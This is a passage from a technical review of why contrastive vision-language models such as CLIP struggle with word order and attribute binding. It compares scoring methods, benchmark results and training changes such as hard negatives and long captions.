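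$$s(I,T) = \log\frac{e^{\ell_Y}}{e^{\ell_Y}+e^{\ell_N}}$$

This gives four scores per Winoground item, as cosine similarity does, so the two kinds of model take the same test. The results are percentages:

| Scorer | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14, pooled vectors | 28.25 | 10.50 | 7.25 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, patch embeddings | 46.75 | 42.50 | 30.00 |
| Random guessing | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |

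LLaVA chose both captions correctly on 187 items and CLIP on 113. After the earlier correction for guessing, the share of items answered without guessing is 29% for LLaVA and 4% for CLIP. Offsets between images also affect LLaVA much less. Of the items that passed Text Score, 64% also passed Image Score for LLaVA and 26% for CLIP. Random scores would give about two thirds.

Anudeep and Poddar point out that mean-erasure brings CLIP's Group Score within two points of LLaVA's. The similarity is misleading because LLaVA was not given the other caption and its chance level was lower.

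### Why caption probabilities mislead

A model that generates text can also score a match without a question. The score is then the probability $P(T \mid I)$ that it would write caption $T$ for image $I$. By Bayes' rule, the comparison between two captions is

$$\frac{P(T_0\mid I)}{P(T_1\mid I)} = \frac{P(I\mid T_0)}{P(I\mid T_1)}\cdot\frac{P(T_0)}{P(T_1)}$$

The factor $P(T_0)/P(T_1)$ compares how common the two captions are as text, regardless of the picture. Suppose "a person on a horse" is 100 times as common as "a horse on a person", and a photograph of a horse on a person favours the correct caption by 20 to 1. The combined odds still favour the wrong caption by 5 to 1. For an ordinary photograph of a rider, the combined odds favour the correct caption by 2,000 to 1, but the image contributes only a factor of 20.

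Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, correct for this by dividing out the probability of the caption itself:

$$s_\alpha(I,T) = \frac{P(T\mid I)}{P(T)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$ the score is the plain caption probability. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the text factor completely, so each photograph in the example would favour its own caption by 20 to 1. $\alpha=1$ is right if every caption in the test is equally likely to be the true one, and $\alpha=0$ is right if captions are as common in the test as in the training data. Averaging the caption's probability over one to three pictures of random noise worked as well for estimating $P(T)$ as using thousands of training images.

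They tested the correction on BLIP, which has a component that writes captions. The "text only" column gives BLIP's scores when it receives noise instead of the photograph. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Chance | Text only | Caption probability | Corrected, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 50 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 68.1 |
| ARO attribution | 50 | 80.7 | 95.3 | 87.9 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 20 | 99.1 | 99.5 | 44.5 |
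| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 50 | 77.1 | 91.0 | 85.5 |

Adding the photograph raised BLIP's score on relations by only 1.5 points, to 89.1%, so the high score does not show that the model has solved the problem. The corrected scores better reflect how much the model uses the image. They may be too low, since full correction tends to favour rare captions, and the wrong captions in ARO are often very strange.

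On Winoground, the correction raised LLaVA-1.5's Text Score from 36.3% to 44.3% and its Group Score from 24.8% to 27.5%. Its Image Score stayed at 37.0% because, for a given caption, dividing by $P(T)^\alpha$ changes the scores of both images by the same factor. Mean-erasure, by contrast, changes image choices but not caption choices, and it is harder to use because it needs a second caption.

Caption probabilities can be a poor basis for search even after correction. BLIP ranked a correct caption first for 19.7% of COCO photographs using caption probability, 46.2% using fully corrected probability, and 71.9% using its matching head.

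### VQAScore

*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) introduced VQAScore, the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no." The model no longer has to generate the caption, so a long or unusual caption does not lower the score just by being improbable text. The model may still be more likely to answer yes to a plausible description.

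The next table gives VQAScore results on Winoground, in per cent.

| Model | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 44.5 | 42.8 | 28.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 45.5 | 41.3 | 29.8 |
| CLIP-FlanT5 | 60.0 | 57.5 | 46.0 |

LLaVA-1.5-13B does no better than the 7B version that Anudeep and Poddar tested with a similar question. Lin and colleagues built CLIP-FlanT5 by replacing LLaVA's language model, Llama 2, with FlanT5, while keeping the CLIP image encoder, the 665,000 training examples and the training procedure. The change raised Text Score by 14.5 points, not much less than the 18.5-point gap between pooled CLIP and LLaVA. A large part of a joint scorer's advantage can therefore depend on which language model it uses.

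Lin and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the direction of attention. In LLaVA, the image patches come before the question and cannot attend to it, so the model processes the image the same way for every caption. In FlanT5, patches and words attend to each other. But FlanT5 was also trained on more than 400 language datasets, many of them questions with answers, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this training from that of attention.

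CLIP-FlanT5 outperformed CLIP ViT-L/14 on relations as well as attributes. On items without counting, comparison or logic, CLIP-FlanT5's Group Score was 59.4% for attributes, 57.3% for spatial relations and 44.4% for actions. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 13.0%, 8.5% and 11.1%. LLaVA-1.5 scored 53.6% on attributes, close to CLIP-FlanT5, but only 27.8% on actions.

Using the probability of "Yes" as the score matters because the answer alone loses information. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (Pandey, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the Winoground captions as questions and counted the models' yes-or-no answers. In these preliminary results, MiniGPT-4 had a Group Score of 5.75% and BLIP 1.5%. A model that answers yes to both captions produces a tie, even if it is much more confident about the right one. Such ties are common. Lin and colleagues, who generated Winoground questions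 by another method, found that LLaVA-1.5 answered yes to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was no.

Splitting the caption into several questions did not help either. One such method turned a caption about an angry person on the phone and a happy person sitting into "is the someone talking angrily?", which doesn't specify which person is meant. With LLaVA-1.5, the method had a Group Score of 15.5%, about half the single question's score. *DEPICT* (2026), a method for checking generated images against their prompts, still uses VQAScore's question for its overall match score.

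### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Later models have closed much of the remaining gap with human performance. On Winoground, GPT-4.1 has a Group Score of 69.75%, about 16 points below the crowd workers and far above the dual encoders.

Models took longer to handle spatial relations. For *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) photographed everyday scenes to build RocketScience, a test of 482 image-text pairs. The two captions in a pair differ only in where the objects are, as in "A chair to the left of a table" and "A table to the left of a chair". The photographs were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data. Dual encoders performed at chance, as did multimodal models that answer directly, including GPT-4o and Llama 4. Models that reason step by step before answering, such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored close to perfect.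 The researchers traced most errors to reasoning about positions, not to finding the objects.

These results show that the images contain enough information and that AI models can use it, but access to patches and words in a single pass was not enough for GPT-4o. The format was easier for the multimodal models than for the dual encoders because each question showed the model both candidate captions or both candidate images. Guessing on the four separate questions would give a Group Score of 6.25%, since the answers are independent, unlike comparisons that share four match scores.

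Small open models now do well on swapped captions too. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a SugarCrepe image with both captions and asked for the letter of the correct one. They asked twice, once with each caption first, because the order mattered. On swapped objects, LLaVA-1.6 chose correctly 89.4% of the time when the true caption came first and 69.4% when it came second. InternVL3-8B averaged 94.1% on swapped objects and 97.7% on swapped attributes, not far below human scores. Both scores are far above those of the text-only baselines, so shortcuts in the wording cannot fully account for them.

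### Single vectors from multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can also work as a dual encoder, which keeps it practical for search. The model processes the image in one pass, with a prompt such as "Summarize the provided image in one word", and the caption in another, with a matching prompt. The vector at the last position of each pass is the embedding, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two embeddings.

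Whether such embeddings beat CLIP's on swapped captions depends on the training method. The table shows SugarCrepe accuracy, in per cent, for several uses of Qwen2-VL-2B. VLM2Vec and VladVA are methods for training a multimodal model to produce embeddings. The first row comes from Kim and colleagues' multiple-choice test.

| Scorer | Swapped objects | Swapped attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, choosing between two captions | 84.3 | 93.2 |
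| Qwen2-VL-2B embeddings, no extra training | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| VLM2Vec-v1 embeddings | 42.0 | 49.5 |
| VLM2Vec-v2 embeddings | 53.9 | 62.5 |
| VladVA embeddings | 76.5 | 82.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 60.2 | 62.3 |

The same gap appears in newer embedding models. Kim and colleagues measured 89.8% and 95.7% for Qwen3-VL-2B as a judge, but 70.2% and 75.1% for the embedding model built from it. Most of the loss seems to come from reducing the image and the caption to two vectors that the model has not yet learned to align. In the table, the embeddings were near chance before any training to produce them, and VladVA's training improved them a great deal. The judge also has an advantage because it can compare the two captions directly. Kim and colleagues instead conclude that training a model to produce embeddings makes it worse at handling composition.

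Ouali, Bulat and colleagues (2024), in *VladVA*, trained their embeddings with a contrastive objective on short captions and next-word prediction on long ones. Their main model starts from LLaVA-1.5-7B, so its Winoground results can be set beside those that Anudeep and Poddar got by asking the same base model yes-or-no questions:

| LLaVA-1.5-7B used for | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
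| Embeddings, no extra training | 18.5 | 11.3 | 6.5 |
| Embeddings, VladVA training | 40.5 | 17.5 | 12.8 |
| Yes-or-no score | 46.75 | 42.50 | 30.0 |

This comparison uses the same base model for both methods, unlike a comparison with CLIP. After training, the single vectors chose captions almost as well as the joint yes-or-no score. The gap of 25 items in Text Score is less than two standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent samples. Much of LLaVA's advantage over CLIP in choosing captions may therefore come from its 7-billion-weight language model rather than from reading image and caption together. However, the embeddings were trained on 8.1 million extra samples that were not used for the yes-or-no score.

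The joint score has a much clearer advantage in choosing images, at 25 points. VladVA's Group Score is still below the 16.67% expected from guessing, so a stronger language model did not remove the offsets found in CLIP. On SugarCrepe++, where each image has two correct captions with different wording, VladVA scored 56.1% on swapped objects and 63.0% on swapped attributes. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 46.0% and 44.5%, and people scored 100% and 96.7%.

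Kim and colleagues tried to keep CLIP's small size by training a new dual encoder to reproduce the internal vectors of a multimodal language model. This raised its SugarCrepe score from 59.7% to as much as 72.1%, but its Winoground score was 7.00% without this training and between 6.00% and 8.00% with it, depending on which model's vectors it reproduced. The dual encoder took about 5 milliseconds to compute an embedding, while Qwen3-VL's embedding model took about 52.

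Readers can't tell from a model's name which kind of score a paper used. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* scores LLaVA by its yes-or-no probabilities but Qwen3-VL-8B by the cosine similarity of two vectors. A low result from cosine similarity would not show what Qwen3-VL-8B can do when it reads the image and caption together.

### Three scores from one model

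Joint scorers usually differ from CLIP in training data as well as in language model and objective. BLIP helps separate these factors because a single training run, on the same web images and captions, produced a cosine similarity, a matching head and a caption generator. The table gives the percentage accuracy of each, from the 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues.

| Test | Cosine similarity | Matching head | Caption probability, corrected |
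|---|---|---|---|
| ARO relations | 63.1 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| ARO attribution | 81.6 | 90.3 | 87.9 |
| SugarCrepe, swapped words | 73.8 | 81.3 | 85.5 |

Reading image and caption together improved accuracy on attributes and swapped words by 6 to 12 points. On relations, the matching head did worse than cosine similarity, and the corrected caption probability did better. BLIP's cosine similarity beat OpenAI's CLIP by about 20 points on attribution. Both compare single vectors, so differences in training can matter more than how a model combines image and caption. The three scores still have different training objectives, and all three tests use one image with two captions, so a scorer could exploit differences in wording. On Winoground, where such shortcuts don't help, the matching head's Text Score was 35.5%, compared with 46.75% for LLaVA.

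## What the training objective and the data reward

BLIP outperforms CLIP on attribution even though both score a match by comparing one image vector with one text vector, which suggests that training can change how much a caption's structure affects the score. It is hard to say whether the contrastive loss or the captions matter more, because the loss penalises a bag-of-words model only when a batch contains captions that such a model would confuse.

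### Searching with shuffled words

Contrastive training rewards a model for finding the right caption or image in a batch. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that a model can do this well without using word order, so training does little to teach it. They tested this on two standard retrieval datasets, using 5,000 images from COCO and 1,000 from Flickr30k. In some runs they shuffled the words of every caption. In others they cut every image into four rows, four columns or nine tiles and put the pieces back in random order.

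The table shows how often CLIP ViT-B/32 ranked a correct match first, in per cent, averaged over three random shuffles.

| What they shuffled | COCO, finding the caption | COCO, finding the image | Flickr30k, finding the caption | Flickr30k, finding the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.3 | 30.1 | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| Nouns and adjectives | 42.0 | 24.4 | 69.0 | 50.1 |
| All words | 34.1 | 20.5 | 58.7 | 42.3 |
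| Image, four rows | 40.2 | 25.2 | 68.7 | 49.3 |
| Image, four columns | 41.0 | 25.6 | 69.9 | 51.1 |
| Image, nine tiles | 28.4 | 20.9 | 55.9 | 41.1 |

With all the words in each COCO caption out of order, CLIP still ranked the right image first among 5,000 for 20.5% of captions, compared with 0.02% by chance. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the losses in accuracy marginal. That description fits BLIP better than CLIP. On COCO, BLIP's accuracy at finding captions fell from 81.4% to 69.0%, while CLIP lost about a third of its correct first choices.

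Even the drops in CLIP's scores may overstate the value of word order. A fully scrambled sentence is unfamiliar as text, and cutting an image into nine tiles breaks up the objects as well as their arrangement. Shuffling only the nouns and adjectives is the closest match to the swapped captions in the earlier tests, because it moves the objects and attributes but keeps the sentence frame. This lowered CLIP's scores by 6 to 9 points.

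A control experiment in the same paper supports the argument more directly. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with the ordinary contrastive loss and no hard negatives. The model got better at matching COCO images and captions, the task it was trained on. It found the right image 42% of the time, up from 30%, and the right caption 59% of the time, up from 50%. But its preference for the original caption over scrambled versions fell from 46% to 36% on COCO and from 59% to 50% on Flickr30k. Scrambled captions never appeared as negatives in this training, so the loss did not penalize the model for scoring them as highly as the originals.

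Yuksekgonul and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment in which Tejankar and colleagues trained contrastive models on bags of words instead of captions and lost little accuracy in zero-shot classification. This experiment tests the claim during training, whereas the shuffled searches tested CLIP after it had trained on captions in their normal order.

### What a wrong caption costs

The loss formula shows why word order is worth so little. For one image, let $s^+$ be the cosine similarity with its own caption and $s_j$ the similarities with the other captions in the batch. The image's loss for picking out its caption is

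$$\log\Big(1+\sum_{j} e^{(s_j-s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

Suppose the true caption scores 0.30, an unrelated caption scores 0.15, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, the lowest value CLIP allows. In the softmax, the unrelated caption then has $e^{-15}$ times the weight of the true one, or about 3 in 10 million. If all 32,767 wrong captions in a CLIP batch scored 0.15, their combined weight would be only 0.01 times that of the true caption. A bag-of-words model can reach these scores, because a list of objects and colours is enough to separate a caption about a dog from one about a bridge. Its loss would then be about 0.01, so learning word order could lower it by at most that much.

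If the swapped caption is also in the batch, the sum gains a term of $e^0 = 1$, because the word-sum model gives both captions the same vector and therefore the same score, 0.30. The loss for this image then cannot fall below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, however good the image encoder is, unless the text encoder separates the two captions.

The gradient differs even more than the loss does. The gradient that lowers a wrong caption's score is proportional to the probability the model gives that caption, which is about 3 in 10 million for the unrelated caption and one half for the swapped one. A wrong caption has little effect unless its score is close to the true caption's. A caption that scores 0.05 below the true one adds 0.007 to the sum, and one that scores 0.01 below adds 0.37.

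Even a large batch rarely happens to include a word-swapped version of a given caption. If a caption among CLIP's 400 million training pairs has exactly one such version, and batches are random, the two land in the same batch of 32,768 about once in 12,000 passes over the data. The probability that they meet during a training run of 30 passes is about 0.25%.

In actual training, many web captions fit their own image badly or fit several images, which keeps the loss above zero for reasons unrelated to word order. Even so, Kamath and colleagues' training run without hard negatives reached a loss of about 0.01. Their run with hard negatives had a loss of about 5.0, far more than the 0.69 that a tie between the two captions would produce, so the model was failing at more than telling them apart.

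A theoretical result points the same way. *Understanding Hardness of Vision-Language Compositionality from A Token-level Causal Lens* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) models images and captions as products of shared hidden causes. It proves that, with unlimited training pairs, the correct text encoder minimises the contrastive loss, but so does another encoder that gives a caption and its swapped version the same vector. The proof does not show that training finds this second encoder. The result also depends on the training data. If the data often contained both versions of a caption, each with its own image, an encoder that gave them the same vector could not match both images, and its loss would be higher.

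### False details that raise the score

Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, tested a different consequence of the same training. Adding a false detail to a caption should lower its score. They used a language model to split the captions of 5,000 COCO images into parts, each either an object with its attributes ("brown horse") or a relation between two objects ("person riding horse"). They started from one true object phrase and added one plausible but false part. For a picture of elephants near a log, "log" might become "log and zebras", or a phrase that places the elephants away from the log.

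The table shows the percentage of 25,606 comparisons in which each model scored the short true phrase higher than the longer half-truth. Guessing gives 50%.

| Model | False object added | False relation added | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 52.9 | 32.9 | 40.6 |
| SigLIP | 56.9 | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 69.9 | 45.2 | 54.6 |

CLIP scored the false description higher in most cases, and in two thirds of cases when the false detail was a relation. The word-sum model from the first section makes the same mistake. If it has one dimension each for elephants, log, near, away and zebras, a picture of elephants near a log has the vector $(1,1,1,0,0)$. The phrase "log" then has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$ with the picture. "Log and zebras" scores only 0.41, so the model correctly ranks it below "log". But "elephants away from the log" scores $2/3 \approx 0.67$,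 because the second correct object raises the score more than the wrong preposition lowers it.

A bag of words would therefore produce low relation scores like these, but they may also have another cause. Every half-truth is longer than the true phrase it extends, and because CLIP was trained on whole captions, it may favour longer descriptions regardless of what they contain. Comparing a true addition with a false one of the same length would remove this advantage.

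Kargi and colleagues blame weak supervision of the individual parts of a caption. The contrastive loss rewards a match between an image and a full caption, but has no term that checks whether each object or relation appears in the image. A caption with five correct details and one wrong one can still match its image far better than any other caption in the batch.

They tested this by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO several times, with the same images and captions but different additions to the loss. One version also matched each image with separate parts of its caption. Another added a false version of each part as a hard negative, such as "white horse" for "brown horse". The table's last column gives the average accuracy at choosing the correct caption on 16 compositional tests.

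| Added to the ordinary loss | False object | False relation | Overall | 16 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68.0 | 36.9 | 48.8 | 52.8 |
| Caption parts | 69.7 | 39.5 | 51.0 | 52.5 |
| Caption parts with false twins | 75.5 | 63.7 | 68.3 | 54.8 |
| Whole captions with shuffled words | 69.8 | 48.3 | 56.5 | 55.3 |
| Parts, false twins and shuffled captions | 75.4 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 57.8 |

Supervising the parts on its own raised accuracy on false relations by only 2.6 points and did nothing for the 16 other tests. The large gain came with the false twins, which put a near-identical wrong answer next to each right one. The ablation supports the loss calculation better than it supports the claim that the parts merely lack supervision.

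Some of the gain also comes from training on examples like those in the test, because the same language-model procedure produced both the false twins and the half-truths. On the tests with two images per item, the average Group Score stayed between 25.7% and 28.3% whatever the researchers added.

### What web captions leave out

Even if hard negatives teach a model structure, the ordinary captions in a batch may supply few of them. According to *SuperCLIP* (2025), web captions are often short, ambiguous and poorly structured, and rare combinations of concepts are unlikely to appear in the same batch unless it is extremely large.

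Negation is one example of structural language that is rare in captions. *Know "No" Better* (2025) found negation terms in about 0.704% of captions in LAION-400M, a public collection used to train many CLIP models. This is still some 2.8 million captions, or about 230 in a batch of 32,768, so models do encounter the words in training. The larger problem is that the negation often has nothing to do with the picture, as in a headline about a chancellor who is not doing enough about fuel prices. Relations seem to have a similar problem, since Kamath and colleagues found that web captions use "left" inconsistently.

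Gurung, Hoffmann and Brox (2025), in *CLIP Won’t Learn Object-Attribute Binding from Natural Data and Here is Why*, used a synthetic dataset to find out which properties of captions stop CLIP from learning to bind attributes to objects. Three common properties of natural data hurt binding: captions mention few attributes, they leave out some of the objects, and people tend to describe whichever object stands out most. Contrary to a common belief, enlarging the batch did not solve the problem.

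These properties would reward a bag-of-words representation. If an image shows a black dog and a white cat but its caption is just "a black dog", the caption names one object and one colour, which can be combined in only one way. A model needs binding only when a caption names at least two objects with different attributes, or when another caption in the batch pairs the same colour with a different object.

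Training data can also reward models for memorizing familiar attribute-object pairs. *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026) tested nine CLIP backbones on synthetic scenes and found that accuracy fell steadily from combinations covered in training to entirely new ones. On ARO's attribution test, 79.8% of the attribute-object pairs in the true captions overlapped with pairs in COCO, compared with 41.8% for the swapped captions. A model that has often encountered "blue sky" in training and never "black sky" can choose the right caption with little use of the image.

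### Larger models and more data

If web data contain some useful examples, a larger model, or one trained on more data, might learn from them. Several families of dual encoder come in more than one size, so evidence on model size is easy to gather. The next table gives results, in per cent, from Anudeep and Poddar, Miranda and colleagues, and others on tests of swapped captions.

| Family | Smaller and larger model | Test | Chance | Smaller | Larger |
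|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI) | ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | Winoground Text | 25 | 31.0 | 28.3 |
| CLIP (OpenAI) | ViT-B/32, ViT-L/14 | SugarCrepe, swapped attributes | 50 | 64.0 | 62.3 |
| SigLIP | base, SO400M | Winoground Text | 25 | 33.0 | 37.3 |
| SigLIP 2 | base, giant | BiVLC swaps, Text | 25 | 55.4 | 57.1 |
| Perception Encoder | base, giant | BISCOR-CTRL Group | 16.67 | 8.5 | 3.8 |

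Model size by itself does not make dual encoders much better at swaps. OpenAI's larger model did no better than the smaller one. The gains for SigLIP and SigLIP 2 are small enough to be sampling error, and Perception Encoder's score fell, perhaps because the test images were smaller than its usual input.

Fine-tuning different sizes of CLIP in the same way shows a similar pattern. When Kargi and colleagues applied their full method to ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, accuracy on false objects was 75.4%, 86.7% and 87.8%, while accuracy on false relations was 65.5%, 61.9% and 64.0%. The better image encoders recognised more objects but were no better at judging how the objects relate.

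Huang and colleagues found that raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the binding information their probes could read from its vectors on every dataset they tried. When objects are smaller in the input, the image encoder may blur details that a caption would attach to them, which is a limit of the input rather than the loss.

Changing the training data has had larger effects than changing the model's size, at least for colour. On ColorSwap, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 picked the right caption for both images in 35.7% of examples, and the version trained on LAION did so in 56.3%. On Winoground, where most items swap relations, the gap was only 4 points. The comparison does not separate the effect of the dataset's size from that of its content, and the training recipes also differ.

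More training data does not seem to help models capture spatial position, since Delisle and Perona's larger LAION model scored higher on ColorSwap but not on What's Up. Additional web captions contain more examples of colour words next to the right nouns, but may add few consistent uses of "left" and "behind".

### Longer captions and shorter phrases

Longer captions mention more objects, attributes and relations, so training on them could correct the faults that Gurung and colleagues identified. Salazar, Elliott and Kementchedjhieva (ACL 2026) tested this in *Long Story Short* by fine-tuning CLIP ViT-B/32 on ShareGPT4V, a collection of 1.2 million images with machine-written captions that average 144 words. They kept the standard contrastive loss and added no hard negatives. They also kept CLIP's 77-token limit, so the text encoder received less than half of a typical caption.

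The main test was SugarCrepe++, where a model passes an item only if both true captions outscore the wrong one, so guessing gives 33.3%. The table also includes LongCLIP, which trained on the same long captions but with a text window of 248 tokens. To preserve what CLIP had already learned, its developers froze the vectors for the first 20 word positions and changed only the next 57. All figures in the table are percentages.

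| Test | Chance | CLIP | Long captions, ordinary training | LongCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SugarCrepe++, swapped attributes | 33.3 | 39.1 | 52.2 | 40.8 |
| SugarCrepe++, swapped objects | 33.3 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 29.6 |
| SugarCrepe++, replaced relations | 33.3 | 47.4 | 53.4 | 48.4 |
| SugarCrepe++, replaced objects | 33.3 | 85.3 | 91.3 | 89.1 |
| ARO order, COCO | 20 | 47.3 | 37.7 | 56.9 |
| ARO order, Flickr30k | 20 | 58.5 | 46.0 | 69.0 |

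The 13-point gain on swapped attributes is good evidence that a model can learn some binding from richer captions without hard negatives. The trained model stayed close to chance on swapped objects, where the swap usually changes who does what. That category has only about 245 items, so a 4-point difference is weak evidence of any change.

Salazar and colleagues also describe their improvement on Winoground as substantial, but their score rose only from 17.2 to 17.5. The drop on ARO's order tests also appeared when Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on COCO's short captions. In both cases, ordinary contrastive training weakened the preference for well-formed sentences, regardless of caption length.

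Salazar and colleagues attribute LongCLIP's weaker results on SugarCrepe++ to its frozen position vectors. Benchmark captions are short, so most of their words fall in positions whose vectors could not change during training. This explanation is plausible, but LongCLIP also has a different text window, and its order scores rose while its swap scores stayed flat. The order tests favour models that recognise ordinary English, which may explain why only the order scores rose.

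The study then repeated the training with three other collections of detailed captions. ShareGPT4V and DOCCI gave the best results overall, although DOCCI has only 14,600 captions, about one eightieth as many as ShareGPT4V. People wrote DOCCI's captions to tell similar images apart. A collection that small also puts similar images in the same batch more often. With random batches of 1,000, any two similar images would share a batch about 7% of the time, compared with one time in 12,000 in CLIP's original training. The two weaker collections were Localized Narratives, whose captions average 30 words, and sDCI, which has language-model summaries for only 7,600 images. The model trained on sDCI got worse on SugarCrepe++ as training went on, a likely sign of overfitting.

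In *No Hard Negatives Required*, Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view of caption length. They argue that a long caption is easy to match with a bag of words, because so many words together identify one image. A short phrase such as "a red couch" is harder to match this way, since many pictures contain a couch and something red.

Suppose, for illustration, that one image in 100 contains a couch, a third of those also contain something red, and a tenth of the couches are red. A batch of 32,768 then holds about 109 images with a couch and something red, and 33 with a red couch. A bag-of-words model can narrow "a red couch" down to the 109, for a loss of $\log 109 \approx 4.7$. A model that binds the colour to the couch can narrow it down to the 33, for a loss of 3.5. The loss therefore rewards binding even without a swapped caption in the batch, although it also treats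 the other 32 red couches as wrong answers.

Pham and colleagues fine-tuned SigLIP on captions and noun phrases extracted from them, and added a loss that matches each phrase to the relevant image patches. They report better scores than the base model on SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++, with a modest drop on ImageNet. The phrases alone may not account for the improvement, because in Kargi and colleagues' ablation, matching images with caption parts alone brought almost no gain. The two experiments differ in base model, training data and the patch-level loss. The patch-level loss may explain the different results, since it acts before pooling mixes the objects together.

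The two views of length are compatible because longer captions give a text encoder more structure to learn from but also make each image easier to identify without using that structure. Salazar and colleagues' results suggest that, for attributes, the benefit of the added structure can outweigh the drawback of easier matching, at least when the model starts from a trained CLIP.

### Captions rewritten by machines

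Replacing web captions with machine-written ones is the obvious way to get detailed text at scale, and ShareGPT4V shows that it can work for fine-tuning. But *SuperCLIP* reports that contrastive models did worse when rewritten captions entirely replaced the web captions, contrary to what researchers had expected. One possible reason is that rewritten captions are narrower in style than web captions and drop names and other details that help to identify an image.

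DreamLIP, a dual encoder pretrained on long machine-written captions, had mixed results in Salazar and colleagues' comparison. It scored 53.0% on SugarCrepe++'s swapped attributes, well above CLIP's 39.1%, but 32.9% on swapped objects, which is chance. On ARO's relations it scored 51.2%, below CLIP's 59.8%. DreamLIP has a larger network than CLIP ViT-B/32, so the captions may not fully explain its higher attribute score.

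Caption quality matters too. DAC and DCI, two methods that combine machine-generated detail with hard negatives, averaged 44.0% and 51.3% on SugarCrepe++, below CLIP's 53.3%. Salazar and colleagues suspect that the captions used in both methods often describe things the picture does not show. Both methods also updated only a small part of CLIP's weights, which may have limited what the models could learn.

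### Changing the data or the negatives alone

Adding a swapped caption to a batch adds one more wrong answer to the comparison without changing the loss formula, so whether it counts as a change to the objective or to the data is partly a matter of naming. Experiments can still vary the wrong answers while holding the images and true captions fixed, or vary the captions while keeping the ordinary loss.

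In their ablation, Kargi and colleagues changed only the negatives, using false examples that closely resemble the true ones (hard negatives). Salazar and colleagues kept the objective the same and trained on long captions. Each change helped by itself, but performance on relations has so far improved more with hard negatives than with richer captions. Both experiments started from a CLIP model already trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, so they may understate the effect of making either change from the start of training.

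Studies that train models from scratch have mostly used artificial scenes. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) trained pairs of small transformers with a contrastive loss and cosine similarity between single vectors, as in CLIP. One encoder processed scenes of up to two objects, and the other processed descriptions of a single object or property. Each object had $C$ properties with $V$ possible values each, which makes $V^C$ possible objects. The researchers trained the models on between 10% and 90% of the objects and tested them on scenes made only of the rest. The wrong answers in these tests swapped properties between the two objects.

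Binding carried over to new objects once training covered enough of the possible objects. With 400 possible objects, training had to cover about half, and with 2,500 or more, about 30%. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%. This is the clearest evidence that a dual encoder with one vector per side can learn binding. The result may also explain why LABCLIP failed on colour-object pairs it had not trained on, since CLEVR has only 24 coloured shapes.

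The experiment cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the negatives, because training supplied both. Every batch included swapped and slightly altered objects as negatives, and the scenes described every object completely. The main models also received each scene as a list of tokens, with markers that grouped each object's properties. Uselis and colleagues report similar findings for scene encoders trained on pixels, including noisy scenes and scenes with overlapping objects.

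They also examined how the successful models store a scene, and found that products of property values explained their vectors best. One extra coordinate shows the idea. Let black be $+1$ and white $-1$, and let dog be $+1$ and cat $-1$. Multiply the two values for each object and add up the results:

$$\text{black dog, white cat:}\quad (1)(1)+(-1)(-1) = 2$$

$$\text{white dog, black cat:}\quad (-1)(1)+(1)(-1) = -2$$

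The coordinate separates the two scenes. The rule also works for combinations that the model was not trained on, because it needs only the value of each property. Across about 500 trained models, the ones that handled new objects best also had vectors that a formula with such products could predict.

CLIP's vectors do not follow such a rule. The researchers trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes with new objects. Once training covered over 30% of the objects, probes recovered the colours and shapes from the predicted vectors more than 80% of the time. For the image encoder, the probes identified the objects themselves at most 20% of the time. CLIP seems to store a separate vector for each familiar combination, and a training set that rewards recognising common combinations would encourage this. If CLIP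 does store vectors this way, the image and text encoders share no rule that would keep their vectors for an unfamiliar combination aligned.

The closest experiment on real images is *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026), which trained ViT-B/16 models from scratch on the three million web images of CC3M. It compared ordinary CLIP training with a version that adds synthetic hard negatives, using the same data for both. Adding them raised ImageNet accuracy from 10.4% to 11.0% with a batch of 4,096, and by 0.3 points with batches of 1,024 and 2,048. The number of synthetic negatives had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 11.0% with 128 of them to 3.1% with 2,048. ImageNet classification does not require word order, so these scores don't show whether adding the same negatives from the start of training would make a model better at choosing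 between swapped captions.

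## Retraining with swapped captions and whether the gains transfer

If CLIP overlooks word order because its training batches almost never contained swapped captions, adding them should fix the problem. Several groups have tried this, mostly by fine-tuning a pretrained CLIP model on a fairly small dataset. The retrained models score much higher on tests whose wrong captions resemble their training negatives, but the gains are much smaller on tests where every caption has its own image.

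### How NegCLIP trains

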